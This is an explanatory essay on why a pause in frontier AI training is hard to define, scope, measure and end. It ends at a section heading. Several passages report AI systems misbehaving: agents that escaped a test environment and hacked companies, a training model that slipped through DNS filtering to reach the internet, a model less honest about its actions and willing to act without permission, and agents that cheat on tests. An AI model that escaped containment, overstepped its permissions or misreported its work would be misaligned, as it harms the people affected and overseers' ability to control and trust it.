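# Why a pause in training more capable AI systems is hard to design

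## What a pause in AI training is and why its design is disputed

A pause in AI training, or moratorium, is a rule or agreement that stops a defined kind of AI training for a time or until some condition is met. Most proposals cover frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Supporters want time for researchers to learn how to control such systems and for governments to prepare for them. Opponents doubt that this time is needed or that a pause would provide it.

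People also disagree about whether anyone can write a good rule for a pause, which is partly separate from the dispute about the danger. A government that wants to stop only dangerous training has to define which training is dangerous, and people who agree about the danger still disagree about how to define it.

### How developers make a frontier model

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the developer runs a very large body of text and other data through the model, which is essentially a long list of adjustable numbers. The model predicts each next piece of text, and a training program measures the error and adjusts the numbers to make later predictions slightly better. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as math problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behavior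 more likely. After training, the developer runs the model for its users. Running the model is called inference, and it doesn't change the numbers. Reinforcement learning also involves inference, since the model has to produce attempts before they can be graded, so a busy data center may be serving customers or training a successor.

William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train its model GPT-6 Astra.

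Progress in AI comes from compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which engineers count in FLOP. Data is the text, images and practice tasks the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods, and better ones let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes for himself, cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

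The inputs to training can partly replace one another, and so can its stages. The newsletter Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, reported estimates by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor. One reason was that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, drew a similar lesson from OpenAI's own figures on how well its models predict text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were almost three years apart but performed about equally well on this measure after pretraining, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages. Pretraining began to improve again from GPT-5.3 onward. A rule that tracked only pretraining would have missed most of what changed in those three years and then become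 informative again.

### Pauses, bans, pacing and licensing

In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a debate about pausing AI. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what "pause" meant. In *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander sorted their positions by when a pause would start and what would end it.

A simple pause starts now and runs for a fixed term. Alexander found nobody in the debate willing to defend one, partly because most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. A surgical pause starts just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers have the most advanced models to study, and lasts about as long as the leader can stop without losing its lead. If the United States were two years ahead of China, it would stop for slightly less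 than two years. This plan depends on knowing how close the danger is and how large the lead is, and perhaps nobody will know either at the time. A regulatory pause lasts until governments have built an agency that can examine new models. A total stop appeals to people who expect dangerous systems to deceive any examiner or do harm during the test.

Permanent bans, meaning total stops with no condition for ending them, are proposed less often than the wording of proposals suggests. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The prohibition would hold until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe, along with strong public support. These conditions are very demanding, but they make the proposal a pause rather than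 a permanent ban.

Pacing limits how fast frontier models advance but lets their development continue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*). He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. The idea is loosely defined. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out the same month that no company had named a model that would arrive later as a result, or said whether slowing down meant an extra week of testing or six months between generations.

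Under licensing, a regulator decides on each developer's application, whereas a pause stops every project the rule covers until the pause ends. David Manheim, a participant in the 2023 debate, proposed an agency modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration that would readily approve small systems and examine frontier models for signs of danger. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, took aviation safety as the model. In practice, licensing can have the same effect as a pause if no applicant can meet the standard. Matthew Barnett, another participant, gave the example of nuclear regulators so strict that construction of new plants nearly ceased for decades.

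### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known request for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), an open letter with 31,810 signatures. It asked all AI labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the model OpenAI had released earlier that month. The letter said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, while other AI research continued.

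Only one of these terms, "six months", has a unit, and "at least" makes it a minimum. The Future of Life Institute did not make the end of the pause depend on completion of the protocols. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, acknowledged that the wider work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

The rule depends on the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4", which has no agreed measure. Responding to this objection in the same answers, the institute wrote that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It proposed no number. Elsewhere on the page it described the target as models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test, since size usually means the count of adjustable numbers in a model, and a smaller model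 with better training can outperform a larger one. Outsiders could not easily have supplied the missing figure, because what they know of GPT-4's training run comes from leaked data. The rule also has to apply before a model is trained, but a developer finds out how powerful the model is by training it.

The other two terms are also vague. The letter doesn't specify who would check that a pause is "verifiable" or what records they could see. Nor does it list "all key actors", though the institute later spoke of "a very small pool" of developers. This vagueness is not a serious fault in an open letter, which is meant to rally support, and the institute followed it with policy recommendations in April. But a legislator who copied the wording into a statute would still have to define the terms, which is the hard part.

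No leading lab stopped training, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in 2025. The question of a pause came up again in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On September 12, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

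### Under-inclusive and over-inclusive rules

Legal theorists have terms for what goes wrong with a phrase like "more powerful than GPT-4". The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalization that serves an underlying purpose. One of his examples is a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule. If the owner wants to spare diners a disturbance, the rule is over-inclusive to the extent that it covers cases the owner did not mean to cover, such as a well-behaved guide dog that would bother nobody. It is under-inclusive to the extent that it misses cases the owner would have wanted to cover, such as a customer who brings a bear or a pig.

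Schauer argues that letting the staff use their judgment would turn the sign into a rule of thumb, with the staff making the real decision. On his account, something is a rule only if people follow it even where it gives the wrong answer. He also observes that letting the guide dog in seems a modest use of authority, while turning the bear away under a rule about dogs looks like making new law. He warns, though, that this impression rests on a view about which official errors are worse. A regulator would face the same asymmetry during a pause, because excusing a harmless training run above the limit is a small favor, while stopping a worrying run below it means forbidding what the rule had permitted.

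The restaurant could instead forbid "disruptive animals" and leave the meaning for later. Lawyers call that a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or official gives a standard its content afterward. Rules therefore take more work to write, and standards take more work to interpret and apply. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate choice. A sign that exempts guide dogs and adds bears is still a rule, and it fits its purpose better than the short one. Some of the misfit that people blame on rules in general therefore comes from using simple rules.

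Kaplow's point about timing matters here because a judgment after the fact comes too late if the fear is that a finished model might cause a catastrophe. Somebody would have to apply the standard before each training run, and if an official does so, the standard is in effect a license.

### The design argument

The difficulty of writing a pause can be put as an argument with five premises.

1. A pause must be stated in terms of something observable.
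2. Anything observable is an imperfect stand-in for danger.
3. The gap between the two lets some dangerous work through and stops some harmless work.
4. The gap widens as methods change and developers adapt.
5. Narrowing it takes technical knowledge that most lawmakers lack.

Carlsmith's preferred arrangement for domestic regulation weakens premise 1 but does not refute it. A developer would submit a safety case, a detailed argument that the next step is safe, to a neutral body that could refuse permission. The body would weigh the argument, so it would not need a fixed line between safe and unsafe models. It would still need an observable criterion for who must apply. Amodei's June proposal uses a compute threshold for this. A harmless project that met the criterion would face a review instead of a prohibition, but a dangerous project that did not meet it would still escape both.

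Hardly anyone rejects premise 2. The Future of Life Institute called compute a proxy, and people disagree about how good a proxy it is. Carlsmith adds that capability is not one quantity, which is a reason to expect problems with any single measure of it. A system that is narrow, or that does not pursue goals on its own, may be very useful without posing the danger of a general, autonomous one.

The disagreement over premise 3 is about how much each kind of error matters, so two people can agree on exactly what a rule would catch and still disagree about whether it is a good rule. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that labs would exploit loopholes in the definition of "frontier", for instance by building models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 and using them more efficiently. She also expected safety research to slow down while it waited for government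 approval. Alexander accepts that regulators tend to block good things along with bad ones. He finds this depressing if the worst AI can do is produce more spam, but perhaps worth accepting if AI might destroy the world.

The pace of algorithmic progress supports premise 4, as does Schauer's remark that even a rule with a perfect fit can meet a case that nobody could have imagined when writing it. Carlsmith answers that governments can tighten a limit over time, but the limit may have to fall quickly. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a threshold has to fall to an eighth of its starting value within two years to stay equally strict. Over ten years it has to fall by a factor of about 33,000, and long before then it would cover a lot of ordinary computing. Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause, because researchers need compute for their experiments,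 or speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. Carlsmith thinks that a large coalition could keep a pause effective for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades.

The lawmakers who sponsored state laws on frontier AI, a technical subject, are a partial counterexample to premise 5. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), they cited AI agents that cheat on tests and hack companies as a warning. But those laws regulate developers without halting training, so their drafters did not have to define which training to stop.

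It is also unclear whether anyone has the missing knowledge. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, which suggests that they did not think the tools were ready (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text, but he did not say what the first limit should be (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*).

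If all five premises are true, any pause will involve mistakes, and careless drafting will add more. To conclude that a pause is a bad idea, one must also claim that the mistakes would do more harm than the extra time would do good. Belrose makes that claim. Barnett comes close, opposing most forms of pause but leaving room for licensing. Carlsmith also worries about bungled attempts, but concludes that governments should prepare now so that they can slow AI development if safety requires it. Someone drafting a treaty could use the same premises as a list of problems to fix, starting with the choice of measure and a schedule for revising it. Manheim came away from the 2023 debate convinced that most of the disagreement was about predictions and very little of it about values.

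## What a pause would forbid, for how long, and what would end it

The 2023 open letter asked labs to pause training, but training includes several activities, and a developer that has to stop one can usually move its people and chips to another. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked in Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* (2023) whether a moratorium would cover only the training of large systems or also related technologies. Some of those technologies, he wrote, might let people build powerful AI with smaller systems or less training.

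### The activities a rule could cover

New pretraining runs are the obvious thing to forbid, because they take months and occupy many chips. If a rule stopped only reinforcement learning (RL), a developer could spend the pause building a stronger base model (one that has been through pretraining but not the later stages) and start RL on the day the pause ended. OpenAI described its slowdown of August 2026 largely in terms of RL. It reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and had kept its largest planned RL run on hold while smaller-scale training continued.

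The opposite omission, forbidding pretraining but allowing further RL, is at least as serious. Such a rule would not cover the training stages that produced nearly all of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. A developer with a good base model could keep producing better models from it for as long as further RL yielded improvements.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, for instance to make a general model good at reading contracts. Many businesses do it with little compute, so whoever drafts a pause would probably want to exempt it. But a large fine-tuning job and a continued training run adjust the same numbers in the model, and no technical boundary separates them. If the exemption has no size limit, a developer can keep training and call it fine-tuning.

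Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. It lets a weaker developer get to within a generation or two of the frontier quickly and cheaply, and Chinese companies have relied on it heavily. If a pause doesn't cover distillation, other developers close most of the gap while the leaders are paused. Leaders can also distill their own large, expensive models into smaller ones that are cheap enough to sell widely. Neither use does much to advance the frontier, so leaving distillation out matters most when the goal is to limit how many developers have something close to the best model.

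Research on training methods needs far less compute than a frontier run and is often published. If a pause doesn't cover this research, developers will be able to train more capable models with the same permitted compute as the pause goes on. Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run, discussed below, is a small example. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research had continued and would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If a pause does cover the research, officials have to police experiments small enough to run in a university computer room. Matthew Barnett argued in the 2023 debate that stopping algorithmic progress would require worldwide monitoring and a police force that suppressed what people ordinarily consider free speech.

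The last activity is a developer's own use of a finished model to write code and run experiments for the next one. This is inference, so a ban on training would not cover it. By 2026 this gap was large. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog that is critical of Anthropic, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

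If a pause let labs keep using their models internally for AI research, a lab could emerge from the pause with better training software and a list of tested ideas. If the pause forbade that use, someone would have to distinguish an engineer who asks a model to speed up a training program from one who asks it to fix the billing system. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for AI research and Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days both depend on that distinction.

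A drafter could specify the result to restrict instead of listing activities. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. This would cover any activity that led to such a system, including ones nobody has invented yet. But it shares a weakness with the open letter's "more powerful than GPT-4", since nobody knows before training whether a model will exceed the threshold.

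### Two hard cases

Suppose a developer takes a finished base model and gives it ten times as much reinforcement learning (RL) as before. A rule against new models does not clearly apply, because the base model is old. A limit on total compute might also allow it. If pretraining took 100 units of compute and the original RL took 10, the new version needs 100 units of RL, which raises the total from 110 to 200, still under a limit of 250. A separate limit on RL would prevent this, and so would a rule against any further training of models above a certain level.

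In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, after testers found that the new model was less honest with users about what it had done and more willing to go ahead without permission. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hoped to do further RL on the same base model and create future generations of GPT-6 from it. A ban on pretraining would allow this, while a ban on all further training would also prevent OpenAI from using RL to repair the faults its testers had found. The same RL run may both repair those faults and make the model more capable, so it's hard to write a rule that permits only the repair.

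The other case is a model trained on DNA and protein sequences with as much compute as a frontier language model. A rule based only on compute would forbid it. That would be a mistake if the pause is meant to keep general-purpose systems under human control, because this model can't write software or make plans. If the pause is also meant to prevent biological weapons, a model that can design viruses may be a better target than most chatbots.

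David Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* (2023) cited MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules that researchers had shown could also design toxic ones, as evidence that AI was already doing or enabling harm. A reader objected in the comments that MegaSyn was a special-purpose model, which a pause on cutting-edge language models would probably not affect. Manheim replied that governments need to track compute for both kinds of model, but this doesn't establish which models a pause should forbid. His post wanted governments to monitor all systems larger than GPT-3 and any model in a field where serious misuse is likely. A pause could work the same way, with a size test for general models and a subject test for biology. Officials would then need to know a model's purpose as well as its size, and to determine the purpose they would have to take the developer's word or inspect the training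 data.

### What Villasenor and Manheim asked

Most of Villasenor's other questions are about measurement. He asked what the size threshold would be, which metric would define size, who would measure it, and whether anyone could write the rule without easy loopholes. He expected the US government to lack the staff and technical means to check compliance, so it would rely on companies and universities to certify that they were doing no prohibited work. But he saw no easy way to list who would have to certify. He thought violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, because data and computing power have endless permitted uses, while uranium and centrifuges have very few.

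The largest training runs need hardware that governments could monitor. The most advanced chips depend on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build, so governments could trace new chips if they wanted to, though a large stock is already in use. A data center with 100,000 chips is also hard to hide. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the chips are being used for inference, further reinforcement learning or new pretraining, and a pause may treat these differently.

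Manheim favored a moratorium, but in 2023 he could not support any concrete proposal for one. None had clear criteria, the agreement of the parties it needed, or a reasonable way to monitor compliance. He took it to be common ground that existing systems would stay in use, academics could keep studying them, and safety research would continue as long as it did not involve building dangerous systems. He wanted future models sorted into three classes, which governments would ban, review or allow, and he left negotiators to decide which models belong in each class. Because technology would quickly outpace any fixed policy, he also wanted a governing body that could change the rules.

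Under his timetable, countries would immediately pass laws that, from 2025, banned training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 that an international body had not reviewed. No such body was ready by then. Proposals also agree less on some points than they once did. Safety researchers often train models to study them, so the condition on their exemption could exclude much of their work. By 2026, at least one proposal called for destroying existing systems.

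### Freezing everyone, or letting the laggards catch up

A pause also needs a limit on capability, and it isn't obvious that every developer should have the same one. Suppose one developer leads, a second is three months behind and a third is a year behind. A regulator could freeze each of them at its current level. This would stop all progress at once, but the regulator would have to measure every developer and write a separate limit for each, and a new company would have no current level to use as its limit. Freezing would also write the current ranking into law, which gives the third developer and its government a strong reason to refuse.

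Alternatively, the regulator could set a common ceiling at the leader's level. This requires only one limit, and developers behind the leader would have less reason to object. But they would keep training, so after about a year three developers might be at the ceiling instead of one, and any of them could break the agreement from that level. The leader would also lose its advantage. WSOC-TV reported Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept up their pace under a common ceiling, they would catch up within about a year. Supporters of a surgical pause, who want the leader to use its lead to work on safety, would find that hard to accept, but people who think the danger is the same whoever builds the system might not mind much.

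A proposal from September 2026 rejects both options because they tie the ceiling to wherever the companies are. It borrows the idea of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb. For AI, breakout time is how long a skilled, well-resourced team would need to get from the permitted level to a gravely dangerous one. The proposal counts an AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or carry out attacks with biological weapons. The ceiling would be low enough to keep breakout time at two to three years, so that other countries could detect a cheater and respond in time.

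The margin is this wide because AI progress can speed itself up. A more capable model helps researchers build the next one, so the last fifth of the way to danger may go faster than the fifth before it. Uranium enrichment is different, because having half the uranium for a bomb does not speed up the enrichment of the other half. The author wants the real margin to be at least a year, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. Regulators could also allow more capable models in exchange for tighter limits on chips. Allowing GPT-6 with a given stock of chips might leave the same breakout time as allowing a weaker model with twice as many. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, regulators would lower the ceiling.

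This explains the purpose of a ceiling better than "no further than today" does, but it needs a forecast that nobody can make with much confidence. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up at Anthropic illustrates the uncertainty. If progress ran three times as fast as the regulator assumed, a three-year margin would last one year and a two-year margin eight months.

The proposal's author expects fully self-improving AI within one or two years at current rates, so a margin of two to three years is already gone. Restoring it would require lowering the ceiling below existing models, and the author suggests destroying the weights (the stored numbers that make up a model) of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's most capable models. Even that would have limited effect, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are six to eight months behind the leaders by the author's estimate, and nobody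 can recall them.

### Fixed dates, conditions and pauses with no stated end

A fixed date is the simplest way to end a pause. Companies can plan around it, and no official has to judge whether AI has become safe. But the pause ends on that date whether or not anyone has used the time well, so a developer can wait it out.

Villasenor thought a fixed end date would not even provide certainty. He predicted that as a six-month moratorium neared its end, some people would want to extend it, some to lift it, and others would want a new framework with a different list of forbidden activities. He called this the "What Next?" problem. Meanwhile, companies would struggle to make decisions about hiring, research and products. Drafters can reduce the problem by specifying whether the pause lapses or continues if nobody acts, so that companies know the likely result of a stalemate. There would still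 be a second political fight, and the default determines whether supporters have to win it to keep the pause or opponents have to win it to end the pause.

Barnett doubts that a pause would end on its planned date. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany imposed a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all of its nuclear plants. The 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests turned into a treaty. He also lists counterexamples, including the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which scientists soon lifted. He expects an AI pause to be extended, as happened with nuclear power, partly because governments might fear a sudden jump in capability once companies could use all their chips again.

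Conditions can instead determine when a pause starts, when it ends or both. One participant in the 2023 debate argued for a pause that begins only when a model does badly on safety tests. Testers might, for example, measure whether a model can copy itself to other computers and keep itself running without help. If it managed 80% of the steps with 80% reliability, its developer would have to stop improving it until there was good evidence that the risk would not arise.

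This design has several advantages. The pause comes later, when safety researchers have more capable models to study. It may also last longer, because visible evidence of danger makes people more willing to stop. It should attract wider support than a ban on everything above GPT-4, since most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system. It also doesn't require any company to give up something it is already doing.

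However, a conditional pause is harder to explain, easier to game, and may start too late if the tests miss something. To address the last problem, the same participant suggested a very sensitive trigger, so that even modest success on the tests would start a pause. That works only if testers examine the model during or soon after training, and it still lets developers build the model that triggers the pause. Manheim objected that international agreements take years to negotiate, so if governments wait for the trigger before they start talking, the pause will come long after it. He was willing to make the pause conditional as long as negotiations began at once.

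The companies have since moved toward conditional limits. Amodei wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. He would leave the thresholds to a government agency. According to UA.News, OpenAI's leaders propose tiers of capability, and a developer would have to show that it could handle the risks of each tier before moving up.

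The condition for ending a pause is harder to set. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Three years earlier, Barnett had argued that if an AI might hide its intentions even from a close examiner, no developer could prove that it was safe within six months, and perhaps not for decades. A pause that required proof would then be indefinite in practice. A drafter could require less than proof, as aviation regulators do, but would have to decide how much risk to accept. Manheim hoped that experts would decide this for one type of system at a time and relax the rules wherever they agreed that the risk was low enough.

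Some people want a pause with no stated end, and Barnett thought in 2023 that one might happen even if few people asked for it. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions with no predictable expiry date that held back advanced AI for more than ten years. He expected such a pause to do a lot of harm by reducing prosperity and delaying medical progress. It would also get harder to enforce every year, because the price of computing has fallen by half about every two to three years. Even if a worldwide ban made chips eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase within about a decade. He argued that maintaining the pause after that might require a global police state, which he would accept only if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent.

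The advocate of conditional pauses replied that governments could also ban AI research and hardware improvements, which seemed much easier than building a police state. These bans would help with the falling price of chips, but the pause would then also forbid two of the activities that are hardest to police.

Part of the dispute about indefinite pauses is over who would join. In his essay of November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, pointed out that the first reason seems to apply only to a pause that China does not join. He wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties took part. The answer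 matters for drafting because better terms on membership and verification could meet the objection if rivals are the only obstacle, but not if even a universal pause would be a mistake.

### Two pauses that companies imposed on themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own training in the second half of 2026. These cases show how developers set the scope, length and end conditions of a pause when nobody else sets them.

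OpenAI's pause began after a model in training reached a public chatbot on September 20. The model was working on a search task and should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of the system that translates website names into network addresses. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped that run and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The Insider (2026), a Russian news site, reported that training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet. Most of the affected work therefore stopped for at most eleven days.

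The pause was unusually broad for the models it covered. An agent that writes and runs code is using tools, so the pause covered much of the internal use that a ban on training would miss. Inference without tools could continue, but the larger exemption came from the words "most capable". OpenAI said the pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been preparing to release as its next flagship, though an outsider reading the announcement could easily have assumed that it did.

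OpenAI set a fairly precise condition for ending its pause. It would restart once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to break its own defenses. An engineer can check whether a hole in a network is closed. But these conditions covered only the defenses around the models, and OpenAI did not require evidence that the models had stopped looking for holes. The training process was already penalizing that behavior correctly when the incident happened, and OpenAI abandoned that run.

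OpenAI also decided for itself whether it had passed. It announced its first "embedded assessors", from four outside organizations, only in mid-November, about six weeks after the restart. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest RL run. An outsider might therefore be able to observe the next pause. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

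The Insider, citing the Guardian, reported that the company would not say when its August slowdown had begun or when work would return to its normal pace.

No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the decision proactive. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behavior matches what people intend. Dozens of engineers moved from work on capabilities to work on safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. The delay applied only to pretraining for that one model. Smaller-scale research continued, and the delay did not prevent further reinforcement learning on Anthropic's existing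 models.

Anthropic will extend the delay if, by its own judgment, it hasn't made enough progress on safety by January. Amodei gave no measurable standard, so outsiders can't tell what would count as enough.

Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that the delay took place. The blog Tech Trenches objected that outsiders never saw the original schedule and will not be able to observe when the run starts, so they have only the company's word for either date. The blog also pointed out that the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its October stock market prospectus, then presented it as a safety measure in November.

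The prospectus counts somewhat in Anthropic's favor. A false statement there would expose the company to legal penalties, so the blog's author accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. Anthropic could also let an outside evaluator see its original schedule and report when pretraining begins. METR's review of the company ended on October 29, too early to observe most of the delay. Even with full access, an evaluator would struggle to establish why the date moved, because companies also postpone large training runs for ordinary engineering reasons.

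## Training compute as the limit

Outsiders could not easily confirm Anthropic's delay. The size of a training run is easier to write into a rule, because the developer can estimate it before the run begins and a large run needs many scarce chips. Most people who draft rules for frontier AI have therefore started with a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which the rule applies.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes using a training compute threshold to trigger a worldwide pause. It rejects tests for dangerous capabilities as the main trigger because testers cannot look for dangers that nobody has thought of. A compute limit needs no list of dangers, and officials can apply it before the model exists, whereas they could not apply a limit such as "more powerful than GPT-4" until the model had been trained. The paper also considers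 memory speed and the speed of the links between chips, which affect how much of a cluster's computing power a training run can use, but it rejects them as too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger.

Compute also used to track capability well. Researchers repeatedly found that a model's prediction error fell as pretraining compute increased, smoothly enough to forecast the result of a larger run. Performance on practical tasks also improved with compute, but less regularly. When developers used similar methods, the largest run usually produced the best model, so limiting compute roughly limited capability.

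### How to count a training run

For pretraining, engineers use the approximation

C = 6ND

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 comes from the work that each parameter involves for each token. Predicting the next token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterward takes about twice as much work, or four more operations. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, so N counts only the parameters active for that token.

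Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so training a model with 10^12 active parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP. This is just under 10^26 FLOP, the usual threshold in American law. Training the same model on 1.7 × 10^13 tokens, about 13% more, would put it just over the threshold.

Suppose the developer does a 10^26 FLOP training run on Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. The run then takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days, and one of 25,000 in just under four months. William Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. On the same assumptions, that is at least 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and more if the chips were newer.

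Converting a number of operations into training time depends on assumptions about how fast the chips run. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a developer who can train at 8-bit precision finishes the same number of operations in about half the time. Someone watching a data center from outside would have to guess both the precision and the share of the chips' maximum speed that the run achieves.

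### The thresholds in law

The best-known compute thresholds come from four legal texts, none of which stops a training run.

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI (2023) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
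| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and incident reports; above $500 million in annual revenue, also a public safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Public safety frameworks and incident reports from developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |

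The executive order set a separate, much lower threshold for models trained on biological data, which addresses one of the hard cases for a pause. Developers would have had to report a model trained on DNA with a thousandth of a frontier model's compute, but not a chatbot trained with the same amount.

A model above the EU's threshold is presumed to have the capabilities the law addresses, but its developer can contest this. The Commission can restrict a risky model's access to the European market, which is the closest any of the four comes to a prohibition. But that power applies to selling the model, so the developer can keep training its successor.

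California's law mostly collects information. An analysis for the California Assembly said that the bill sets no particular safety standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the aim as producing evidence for later policy. The California Assembly's committee amendments first set the revenue test at $100 million to avoid overburdening startups. The final law raised it to $500 million, as Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* reports.

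Lawmakers could set these thresholds approximately because, if 10^26 is too low, a harmless developer only has to write an unnecessary report. A pause at the same threshold would cancel that developer's project, so a pause needs a much more accurate threshold than these laws do.

### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

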